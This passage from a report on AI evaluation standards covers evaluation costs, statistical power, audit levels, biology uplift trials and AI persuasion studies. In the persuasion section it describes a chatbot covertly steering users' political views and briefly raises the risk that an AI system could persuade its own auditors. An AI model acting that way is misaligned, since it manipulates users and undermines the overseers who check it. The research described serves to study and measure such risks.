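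This route keeps all the later votes, so an objector loses no formal rights. It can shorten the preparation stage, where Part 8 of the 42119 series spent so long, but only by moving the work earlier. NIST announced the project in March 2025 and took comments on an outline until 12 September, and a group in its consortium was still working on the draft in 2026.

The pace of change in AI is also the reason NIST's *Outline* (2025) gives for not prescribing methods. The standard will instead define terms, explain how to choose objectives and set out what an organisation needs before it can test well. An appendix will list current methods with their strengths and weaknesses, though NIST acknowledges that the list will be incomplete.

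The definitions could still be useful. The outline uses "evaluation" as the general term and "testing" for evaluation that follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. It also separates verification from validation, as Part 3 of the 42119 series does. A supplier could verify that a customer-service agent met its specification before any shop had bought it, but nobody could validate the agent for its intended use without knowing which shop would use it and for what.

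The Frontier Model Forum (2025) told NIST that the outline was too general for the most advanced models. It contrasted them with software that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. Such software has narrow inputs and outputs and well-understood risks, so it is fairly easy to decide what to test. Nobody can list in advance everything that a general-purpose model might do. The Forum asked for an appendix with separate guidance for these models, for clear distinctions between testing a model and testing a complete system, and for rules on involving specialists such as virologists.

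It also recommended that evaluators consider marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Such a rule does not go out of date when new tools appear, because the evaluator updates the comparison. However, each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so ten models could each add a small risk that looks acceptable while the total risk grows.

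The Forum's request is reasonable, since guidance that treats an X-ray classifier and a general-purpose model alike will miss much of what matters about the general-purpose model. But the Forum asks for the most detail where methods change fastest, and it recommends its own reports on its members' practices as source material. If NIST copied those practices into the draft, SC 42 would start from a text that reflected what large developers already do.

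### Does a lasting standard have to be vague?

NIST's choice suggests a general argument against standards for AI evaluations. Methods change faster than committees can revise their documents, so a standard that names a method will soon be out of date. A standard that names no method leaves the evaluator to decide whether the testing was good enough. If both claims are true, no standard can stay current for long and also be specific enough to determine whether testing was good enough.

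A standard that fixes the number of attempts at a task, for example, can go out of date as prices fall. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of completing a hacking task on each independent attempt, and a standard requires ten attempts because an attacker with $100 could afford ten at $10 each. The chance of at least one success is about 10%. If the price falls to $1 two years later, the same attacker can afford 100 attempts, and the chance of success rises to about 63%. An evaluator who follows the standard will still report about 10%. A vaguer rule, such as "allow enough attempts", would have stayed current, but an auditor could not have used it to decide whether ten was enough.

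A formula can do better than either rule. If the standard had required as many attempts as $100 would buy, the evaluator would have made ten attempts in the first year and 100 in the third. An auditor could check the calculation in both years. The $100 figure may also need to change, but probably less often than the price of running a model changes.

Some specific rules also last because they do not depend on current technology. Statisticians have long kept the data they use to adjust a method separate from the data they use to judge it, and the International Network's guidance applies the same idea to prompts. An auditor can fail an evaluation that breaks this rule, whatever model the evaluator tested.

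Auditors can settle the clearest cases with even a general standard. In the earlier example, the developer of model A cited a bank's test, which allowed one attempt at each task, as proof that the model could not help criminals. Under NIST's outline, evaluators would explain their objectives, their choices and what they could not measure. An auditor could use that requirement to reject the developer's claim, even without a rule on the number of attempts. The outline would help much less if the developer had allowed 20 attempts and the auditor thought it should have allowed 50.

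Even vague guidance, which avoids the details most likely to age, can need updating within about two years. ISO published ISO/IEC TS 25058, guidance on evaluating the quality of AI systems, in January 2024 and by February 2026 had marked it for revision (ISO, 2024). A document with almost the same scope, which appears in the AI Standards Hub's *Artificial intelligence — Quality evaluation guidelines for AI systems*, does not give exact metrics or thresholds.

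The argument is strongest for the choice of test. No formula can predict in 2026 which hacking benchmark will be informative in 2029, but a committee can put the lasting rules in the main text and let a smaller group maintain a list of approved tests. Common software would make it easier to swap one test for another. Paskov and colleagues use "portability" to mean that different organisations can run the same evaluation without much extra engineering, and they give UK AISI's Inspect software as an early example. China's standard already works similarly, with fixed pass marks and questions that developers replace every month.

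The group that maintains the list would have a lot of power. If it replaced an easy hacking test with a hard one, a model could move from "dangerous" to "safe" without any change to the main text. The committee could require notice and a short comment period before each replacement, which might take two months instead of three years. It could also let any national body that objected demand a full vote.

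## What rigour costs and how standards ration it

Evaluators pay to follow a standard every time they test a model. A one-line rule, such as "run each task eight times", can multiply the computing bill by eight. If few evaluators can afford a requirement, the rest will either ignore it or stop testing, so the committee writing a standard has to decide where rigour is worth the money.

### What evaluators pay for

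An evaluation can incur costs for computing, expert time to write and check the tasks, human comparison groups, transcript review, secure access to the model, and reporting. Computing is the easiest to price. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists the cost of running one model or agent once on various benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What one run covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
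| HELM, a broad set of language tests (2022 prices) | 42 scenarios | $85 to $10,926 |
| τ-bench, customer service | All the airline tasks | $0.31 to $180 |
| GAIA, tasks for a general assistant | All tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-bench, machine-learning competitions | 75 competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench, repeating published AI research | 20 papers | About $9,500 |

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests agents under common conditions, spent about $40,000 on one pass through nine benchmarks with nine models. Eight passes would cost about $320,000 and might change the conclusion. On τ-bench, performance can drop from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent has to succeed in all eight runs.

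Evaluators can save money by limiting how much a model reasons, but this may hide some of its ability. Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing firm, ran Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort settings on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. The model scored 66 at the highest setting and 58 at the lowest, where it produced about an eleventh as much text. The "xhigh" setting cost 28% less per task than the highest and scored only one point lower. It would suit most buyers, but the lowest setting would be a poor basis for claiming that the model cannot do something.

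A more expensive test is not necessarily a better one, so a standard that required a minimum budget would reward waste. Hugging Face reports that on a set of web-browsing tasks, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%.

Writing the tasks can cost far more than running them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that EquiStamp, a third-party evaluator, was asked to build a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark from serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive said the company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million.

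Human comparison groups are expensive too. RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, compares models with human experts, who made 71 attempts at its tasks of up to eight hours each. That is up to 568 hours of work, or about $57,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. The computing for one pass by a model costs $140 to $840. Evaluators have to pay for computing each time, but they can reuse the experts' results for every later model.

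The work of reviewing transcripts grows with the number of runs. One pass of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard produced 21,730 transcripts. Reading 5% of them at ten minutes each would take 181 hours, or more than four weeks for one person. When the project analysed its logs, it found that one agent set-up for τ-bench had leaked test data, and it removed that set-up.

Secure access requires engineering and negotiation as well as computing. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unused AILuminate prompts. Both sides approved the code before the encrypted prompts and encrypted model entered a sealed computing environment at Google. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. This arrangement kept the prompts hidden from Google and the model's internals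 hidden from AVERI.

Reporting is probably the cheapest part of an evaluation if evaluators keep good logs from the start, and it can lower other people's costs. Hugging Face points out that a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same test on the same model. If the first published the result for each task in a common format, the others could spend their money on new questions.

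### The price of precision

A score's margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the margin takes four times as many questions. For a model that scores 80%, 200 questions give a margin of 5.5 points, 800 give 2.8 and 3,200 give 1.4. An evaluator who pays experts for each question will pay 16 times as much for a 1.4-point margin as for a 5.5-point margin.

To compare two models, an evaluator can work out in advance how many questions will probably reveal a difference of a given size. This is a power calculation. If each model answers its own set of independent questions, the number needed for each is about

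n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' true success rates. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference between equally good models to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference of the chosen size. For models with true rates of 80% and 84%, the top line is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1344), or 2.308. Dividing by 0.04² gives about 1,440 questions per model. With only 200 questions each, the evaluator would detect the difference about 18% of the time.

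The questions also have to be independent. If an evaluator writes five questions about each of 288 documents, a model that misreads a document may get all five wrong. If results on questions about the same document have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,440 questions provide only as much information as 480 independent ones.

Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the number needed, because only the questions on which they differ then affect the comparison. If D is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, and d is the gap between their true rates, the formula becomes

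n = 7.84 × (D − d²) / d²

| Share of questions on which the results differ | Questions needed to detect a gap of 4 points |
|---|---|
| 29.6% (successes are unrelated) | 1,440 |
| 20% | 970 |
| 10% | 480 |
| 6% | 290 |

In the top row, knowing whether one model got a question right does not help predict whether the other did, so sharing the questions does not reduce the number each model must answer. It does mean the evaluator writes one set of 1,440 questions instead of two. Two versions of the same model will often agree on most questions, and a few hundred may then be enough.

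The same arithmetic makes human uplift trials expensive. Few cost figures are public, but the size of the trials gives a rough idea. If 20% of people would complete a laboratory planning task with an internet search and 30% would complete it with a model, the first formula gives about 290 people in each group, or 580 in all. Paying each of them $40 an hour for 16 hours would cost about $370,000, before paying experts to grade the plans.

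Poor supervision would make the trial more expensive because it would need more participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers plan controls against contamination, which occurs when people in the comparison group use the AI they are supposed to do without. If a fifth of that group did so and got the full benefit, the group's success rate would rise to 22%, and the organisers would need about 470 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting the effect.

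### A floor for everyone

A standard can set a minimum for every evaluation and require evaluators to meet it or explain why they did not. The guidance from AI Evaluation Consensus's Delphi study takes this approach.

Two university researchers, for example, have two weeks to compare two chatbots for a city council that wants one to answer questions about housing benefits. They have 160 working hours between them. If they spend half of that time writing and checking questions, at 20 minutes each, they will have 240 questions. A standard that required at least 1,440 would rule out their study. If the standard instead required them to state the smallest gap between the chatbots' scores that they could reliably detect, they could comply in a few minutes. If the chatbots' results differ on 10% of the questions, that gap is about six percentage points, and the council can decide whether a smaller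 difference would matter.

Some useful checks cost almost nothing to run. According to Hugging Face, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original version of τ-bench, because the right outcome for many of them was to change nothing. A minimum standard could require evaluators to run such an agent before they trust any score.

Access is often the main limit on evaluating a frontier release. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a new model, and researchers often share a single connection with a usage cap. An evaluator with five days and 200 agent attempts a day can run 125 tasks eight times each. Meeting a floor of 500 tasks, each run eight times, would take 20 days. The evaluator could truthfully report that the developer didn't allow enough time, but if every report said so, the floor would have no effect. For such releases, the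 standard needs to make the developer responsible for allowing enough time, as the EU Code of Practice does when it gives 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

A minimum standard for everyone also tends to be set at what the poorest participants can manage. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, gathered experts who supported "minimum viable evaluations" because many governments and development organisations cannot afford the most advanced methods. *FUTURE-AI* (2023), a consensus guideline for AI in healthcare, reports that its experts judged a recommendation for third-party clinical evaluations impractical at scale, especially where resources are limited. That judgement may be sensible for a rural clinic, but a company that sells diagnostic software to hundreds of hospitals could afford an outside evaluation.

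### Light tests first

Staged testing starts with light tests and goes deeper only where the results give a reason to. UK AISI summarises advice along these lines from France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, in which evaluators first decide which results would change the next step.

Using a light test to decide which models need a deep one can save a lot of money. Suppose ten of 100 models have a dangerous capability, and a light test costs $1,000 per model while a deep one costs $50,000. The light test flags nine of the ten dangerous models and 20 of the other 90, so 29 models go on to the deep test. The total is $1.55 million, compared with $5 million for testing every model in depth, but the light test misses one dangerous model. Lowering the threshold for a deep test might catch it, but would also mean more deep tests on harmless models.

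The EU law principle of proportionality offers a way to judge such a trade-off. It requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced. As Mougan and colleagues apply it, an evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk, necessary if no less burdensome evaluation is equally informative, and balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. It is difficult to judge whether two evaluations are equally informative, because one hacking test may be more realistic while another covers more kinds of flaw, and no single number captures both. Mougan and colleagues want evaluation designers to document each evaluation's burden and effectiveness so that regulators can compare evaluations.

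Working in stages suits the two researchers. They could first write 40 questions in about 13 hours. If one chatbot answers 36 correctly and the other 22, the council can drop the second, and the researchers can spend their remaining time studying the first one's mistakes. If the scores are 36 and 34, they write the other 200 questions. They should set the stopping rule before they start, because testing twice for a significant difference at the 5% level can raise the risk of a false positive to almost 10%.

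Testing in stages helps less with a frontier release. Axios reports that many frontier models already score highly on routine hacking tests. A light test would therefore flag nearly all of them, and the evaluator would have to run the deep test anyway. Running the stages in sequence would also use up scarce time. An evaluator with a week would do better to prepare the deep test in advance and start it on the first morning. A developer might object that a deep test would delay its launch, but Mougan and colleagues would weigh burden partly by how far a company's constraints are self-inflicted, and companies usually set their own launch dates.

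### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much confidence an audit of a leading AI company can support. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. They take less on trust at the higher levels and examine the whole organisation, including its security, internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions.

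Level 1, the best of current practice, would be the baseline for frontier AI. Level 2 would be the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art, and would give auditors more non-public information than level 1. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Many of the proposal's contributors could gain from a larger market for audits, because they work for organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which assess AI companies.

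The levels would not help the two researchers much, because they are testing a public chatbot rather than auditing a company. They could still borrow the idea of stating what they took on trust. If the supplier told them that the council would receive the same version they tested, they should state in the report that they did not verify this.

Under the proposal, auditors would assess slow-changing matters, such as governance, at regular intervals, review each new model when it arrives, and monitor fast-changing parts automatically. Their findings would lapse when the underlying assumptions no longer held. Because the auditors would already know the company, they could spend the short period before a frontier release on what had changed instead of starting from nothing. This requires permanent access, which few companies currently give to outsiders.

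Matching the level to the stakes does not work at the top of the scale, because no auditor could provide level 4 if a government decided that a model was dangerous enough to need it. The government would have to stop the release or accept a weaker audit, and a standard that only required the level to fit the risk would not specify which. Brundage and colleagues recommend research and early pilots to make the higher levels possible.

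### Who pays and who is shut out

Fixed costs are hardest on small organisations. A $100,000 evaluation would take 10 per cent of annual revenue at a company that earns $1 million, but 0.001 per cent at one that earns $10 billion. Mougan and colleagues therefore weigh burden against the provider's size and capacity. This is fair when two companies' products pose different risks. It is harder to defend when a small firm releases a model as capable as a large firm's, because the firm's size does not make the people it could harm any safer.

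Small evaluators face the same problem. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that running SWE-bench Verified had come to cost thousands of dollars for some models. It argued that rising prices had made independent academic benchmarking too expensive in some areas and had helped private firms such as Artificial Analysis to grow. If a standard required eight runs of every evaluation, even more of the testing would pass to the companies that build the models and the few evaluators large enough to afford it.

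Letting developers pay for evaluations solves the budget problem but makes evaluators depend on the companies they test. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. They also suggest tiered certification with specialties, which could let a three-person firm qualify to test for biological risks without having to audit a whole company.

Public money could go to the parts of evaluations that many evaluators share. A government that paid once for a set of expert-checked questions or a human comparison group would lower the cost of every later study that used it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes four arrangements: governments build evaluations themselves, work with contractors, give grants to third parties, or leave the work to AI companies. It also recommends public tools and accreditation to support a varied market.

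Requirements that are easy to meet carry a different danger, because an evaluation can satisfy them and still have little chance of detecting the change it is supposed to look for. Suppose a standard asks only for a comparison with the previous model, and a developer runs 200 questions on each. The new model is better at a dangerous task, with a true success rate of 84% against 80%. If the two sets of questions were independent, the developer would find no statistically significant difference about four times in five. It could then truthfully report "no significant difference" and add no safeguards, while still meeting the standard.

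### When a cheaper version is good enough

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to balance statistical power against their budget when choosing how many questions and runs to use. It leaves open whether using versions of evaluations that need less compute counts as good practice.

The evidence for shortening fixed sets of questions is encouraging. Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%, and cut the computing for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. The short version of MMLU is much more accurate than a random sample of 100 questions would be, because earlier models' answers show which questions are most informative. For the same reason, it may fail on a new model with an unusual pattern of strengths.

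Agent tests are harder to shorten, and the best savings Hugging Face found were between two and three and a half times. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) studied ways to use fewer tasks on eight agent benchmarks. Terminal-Bench is a good one for checking whether a shorter test still works for a new agent design, because it had results for 101 agents built on 23 kinds of supporting software, while the other seven benchmarks had only two kinds each. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts from the start of an attempt whether the agent will succeed, and checks its predictions on agents left out of the training data. The obvious risk is that it will misjudge an agent that starts badly and then recovers.

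A standard could allow a shorter version of a test if the evaluator labels it as one and shows that it agrees with the full test on models similar to the new one. The two versions must also agree on the quantity that matters for the decision. Hugging Face describes a method that keeps only the tasks that earlier agents passed 30% to 70% of the time, since tasks that nearly every agent passes or fails do little to separate them. This is sensible for a buyer who wants a ranking, but a regulator would lose the tasks that no earlier agent could do, and a new model's success on one of those may be the first sign of a dangerous capability.

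## Disputes over what a result says about harm

People can agree that an evaluation was thorough and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. More rigorous evaluation settles some of these disagreements but barely affects others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a literature review, sorts unsolved problems into types because different types call for different responses. Disputes about results also need to be sorted by the response they call for.

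### Four kinds of disagreement

Suppose a model scores 70% on a test of dangerous chemistry. One critic has found mistakes in the answer key and thinks the score is wrong. Another accepts the score but thinks the questions test memory, not the ability to plan an attack. A third says poisoners usually fail because they cannot get the materials, so a model that knows chemistry adds little harm. A fourth accepts that the model makes an attack slightly more likely but thinks its value to students and chemists justifies the risk.

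| What people dispute | What could resolve it |
|---|---|
| Whether the score is right | Checking the answers, rerunning the test, adding questions |
| What the score measures | Comparing scores with performance on the real task |
| What it implies for harm | Evidence from outside the test about who would attempt an attack and what stops them |
| How much risk is acceptable | A decision by someone with the authority to make it |

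A better procedure can settle most disputes about scores and narrow disputes about what a test measures. How much harm a model could cause is also a question of fact, but the evidence is hard to get because serious attacks are rare and nobody can run experiments on real attackers. Whether a risk is acceptable is not a question of fact. A procedure can establish who decides and what they must publish, but it cannot show that a risk of one in 1,000 is tolerable.

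### Two biology studies with different answers

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of AI help with laboratory work, which ran for eight weeks in 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that model parts of the process of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The staff who assessed the work did not know who had used a model.

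The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from the models. If models had raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the difference.

People who had the models also did better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined the tasks and estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. People worried about misuse can cite the 1.4 and sceptics can cite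 the main outcome without either group misreporting the trial.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based work. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts working without models on three of the four sets that experts had tried. The study had only 57 participants, but the 95% range for the effect was 2.6 to 6.9 times, so chance is unlikely to explain it. A few participants found some of the questions online.

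The two studies are compatible. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares them, suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. People who accept both results can still disagree about which kind of work would limit an attacker.

### From test questions to laboratory work

Models' scores on biology tests keep rising. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model scored higher on three of four knowledge benchmarks than any model the organisation had previously tested. But several conditions must be met before a novice can succeed by using a model's knowledge.

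In a hypothetical case, a model correctly answers 90% of the questions that experts write. Novices ask their own questions clearly enough to get the right answer 60% of the time, recognise and follow it 70% of the time, and carry out the work correctly 40% of the time. Their chance of completing one task is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 15%. Raising the model's test score from 90% to 99% increases that chance only to about 17%. If the model instead gets better at understanding vague questions, so that the 60% becomes 90%, the chance rises to about 23%. A knowledge test would detect only the first improvement, although the second raises the novices' chance of success more.

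Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not have recognised wrong answers or known what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a manual skill is easier to learn by watching someone do it. Many readers took the trial as proof that "tacit knowledge", the practical know-how people gain from experience, matters.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) offer a rival reading based on the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. They examined a task that began with a planning step people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 participants with access to models as having planned correctly, because the materials they requested included the right ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 of them went on to use a plan that could have worked. Twelve completed the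 task, so the success rate on the hands-on part could be as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of 56) on the original count.

The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect. Nobody can know whether the people with bad plans would have failed in the laboratory anyway. But the reanalysis shows how detailed records can narrow a dispute about what a result measures, because the notebooks made it much easier to separate poor planning from poor laboratory work.

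### What developers concluded

Developers have to choose safeguards before the evidence is conclusive, and they handle the uncertainty differently. In 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability, which triggered extra safeguards, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts all three GPT-5.6 models in the same category.

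Beam's developer drew a more reassuring conclusion from a small trial it ran. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the trial tested whether Beam helped novices plan a biological attack more than another model, Kimi K3, did. It had a significant outlier and no statistically significant result. The developer concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors", and used the trial as one input to its risk assessment. The comparison cannot support that conclusion by itself, because it could easily have missed a real difference, as the laboratory trial could, and because two models that help equally might both help a great deal.

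A larger trial would have improved the evidence on Beam, but the developer would still have had to decide which mistake is worse, restricting a harmless model or releasing a dangerous one. OpenAI's choice reflects a judgement about acceptable risk, with more concern about the second mistake.

Anthropic has separate thresholds for two biological and chemical risks. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. A "CB-2" model could replace the rare experts an attacker would need in order to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic placed its Mythos 5 model below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Later that year it also placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, again with some uncertainty. MCNAIR, an external reviewer of that decision, encouraged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third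 parties and to run more studies with people.

Anthropic can learn little about CB-2 from the trial with novices, because a model that barely helps a beginner might still save an expert months of work. One of the trial's authors stresses in METR (2026) that it addressed only one route to harm, and that trials of expert teams will be much harder to design.

### Why the same data leaves experts apart

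Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records to predict the laboratory trial's results. The median forecaster expected 27% of the participants with access to models to complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Yet after learning the results, only 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, while 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

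Their first estimates had a median of 0.3%, but the middle half spanned a 200-fold range, from 0.005% to 1%. The trial could not resolve that disagreement because it did not measure how many people would attempt an attack, whether they could get materials or how well governments would respond.

Two experts can accept the same trial result and still disagree about how much it raises the risk of harm, because they disagree about how much of that risk comes from novices. Suppose both start with a risk of 0.3% and accept that models make novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed. The one who thinks novices account for 5% of the risk raises her estimate to 0.31%, while the one who thinks they account for 80% raises his to 0.40%.

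Parry and colleagues also asked what would follow if a future trial found that 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without. The median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. By the same simple arithmetic, someone who thought novices accounted for about a third of the risk would raise their estimate by that much.

The forecasters' estimates moved closer together in the second survey. By then they had seen both the trial's results and one another's forecasts, so it is unclear how much of the shift came from the results.

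### The NTI working group

A group of evaluators is trying to work out where such disagreements come from. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, runs the group with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, and SecureBio gives technical advice. The participants come from organisations that evaluate AI's biological capabilities in China, the EU, the UK and the US. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, published in August 2026, sets out the group's plans.

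The group wants to establish when results from different organisations are comparable, which capabilities matter for biological risk, how valid current tests are, and what further evidence a decision needs. It plans to produce a research agenda, a classification of evaluations and a shared reporting template. It will not test or certify models, or decide whether companies should release them.

Participation is by invitation, and NTI does not publish the list of members. Participants may not attribute remarks made in meetings to a person or organisation. They may discuss only information that is already lawfully public, and only in general terms, without sharing exact prompts, ways to bypass safeguards or laboratory instructions.

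These rules help competitors, and people who answer to rival governments, speak candidly, but they also prevent outsiders from seeing whose interests the group represents. Because members can discuss only public information, they could compare published methods but could not check a company's verdict that depends on unpublished results.

In one planned exercise, participants will each apply the same finding to decisions about safeguards, deployment and release. They will then work out whether their answers differ because of how they interpret the evidence, which attackers and conditions they assume, or what thresholds they use. If two of them accept the 1.4-fold estimate but only one would restrict the model, they should be able to tell whether they disagree about the number of likely attackers or about how much risk to tolerate.

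### Persuasion and the choice of setting

Two large 2026 studies of persuasion seem to support opposite conclusions about how worried people should be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to an AI model raised the average donation by 21p and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7p.

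In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave US voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 of the voters to different versions. One version covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support by about 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved support by 21 points.

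The open conversation had a large effect, as in earlier experiments, so the two studies do not conflict over how persuasive AI can be. The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade people. It brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers changed the platform to encourage talk about the economy. Its arguments were also brief, and among people who received them, the estimated effect was about a fifth as large as the open conversation's.

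A message's total effect on public opinion depends on how many people it reaches and how far it moves each of them. If 1% of a chatbot's users had an open conversation that moved them by 21 points, average support among all users would shift by about 0.2 points. About 5% of users would need to have such a conversation to match the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. A standard that tested only persuasiveness would not measure how many people a message reaches.

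The realistic setting depends on who is doing the persuading. The field experiment fits a company that secretly instructs its chatbot to favour a policy. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments are a closer match for a campaign that texts voters and openly argues with them, although their participants were paid to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention the danger that an AI system might persuade its auditors. Reach would hardly limit such a system, because auditors have to read what it writes.

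Smaller choices in test design also affect the result. The models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments typically wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the models to human speed and length, coached debaters matched them. The models' effect also shrank over time, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later. An evaluator interested in a vote next week would use the first figure, and one interested in lasting changes of opinion would use the second.

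Velez and colleagues acknowledge that their study could overstate or understate how much a chatbot would change people's opinions in other settings. They chose a topic on which opinions should be easy to change, and paid people to keep using the chatbot. But they also told the chatbot to be restrained, and a determined company could train a model specifically to persuade. Such a company might lose customers, because users of the covert version rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

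People could agree on the figure and still disagree about how much harm it implies. In a referendum where everyone used such a chatbot, a one-point shift could raise support from 49.5% to 50.5% and change the result. The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% range from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Some people would object to any covert attempt to steer voters, however small its effect, and no measurement could prove them wrong.

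### Should evaluations use risk models?

A risk model, which security specialists often call a threat model, is an explicit account of how what a test measures could lead to real harm. According to UK AISI, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has not settled whether evaluations should use risk models. Supporters argue that risk models tie evaluations to concrete scenarios instead of abstract capabilities. Other participants point out that some evaluations, such as those of performance on public benchmarks, are not meant to measure risk.

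The persuasion studies strengthen the case for risk models, which set out the route to harm. Without one, readers who see that AI beat champion debaters have to guess what this means for an election, and their guesses will differ. Evaluators can also use a risk model to decide what to measure. NTI notes that a higher score on a knowledge test may be poor evidence of increased risk if a lack of materials or practical skill would still stop an attacker. An evaluator with a risk model would know to check whether an AI model could help people past those obstacles.

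There are good arguments against making a risk model compulsory. The bank choosing between two AI models did not need a theory of how criminals behave. One result can be relevant to many risks, and a test built around a single scenario may miss an unexpected danger. The people who write a chemistry test may know little about terrorism, so their risk model could be guesswork. A detailed risk model could also give an attacker ideas.

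Most of these objections are to requiring a risk model for every evaluation. A standard could instead require one only from anyone who uses a result to make a claim about harm. The bank could then compare its two models without a risk model. A developer that cited the bank's test as proof that its model could not help criminals would have to say which criminals it meant, what tools they would have and how many attempts they could make. The public version could stay general, with the sensitive details available only to authorised reviewers.

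### What a standard can require when the verdict is disputed

A standard can require evaluators to state their risk model, their main assumptions and the result that would change their verdict. The entries in this table are invented, but they fit the two cases.

| What the report states | Biology trial | Persuasion trial |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | A novice uses a chatbot to make a known biological weapon | A company secretly uses its chatbot to promote a policy |
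| Main assumptions | The novice has a laboratory and materials, and can get round the safeguards | The company wants to avoid detection, and users rarely discuss politics |
| What would change a verdict of low risk | Models raise novices' success rate by at least 15 points | Covert persuasion moves support by at least 3 points |

Someone who rejects an assumption can then see how much depends on it. If readers think most attackers would never get a laboratory, they will conclude that the biology trial overstates the danger. A reader who expects people to discuss politics with chatbots much more often in future will give less weight to a small effect today.

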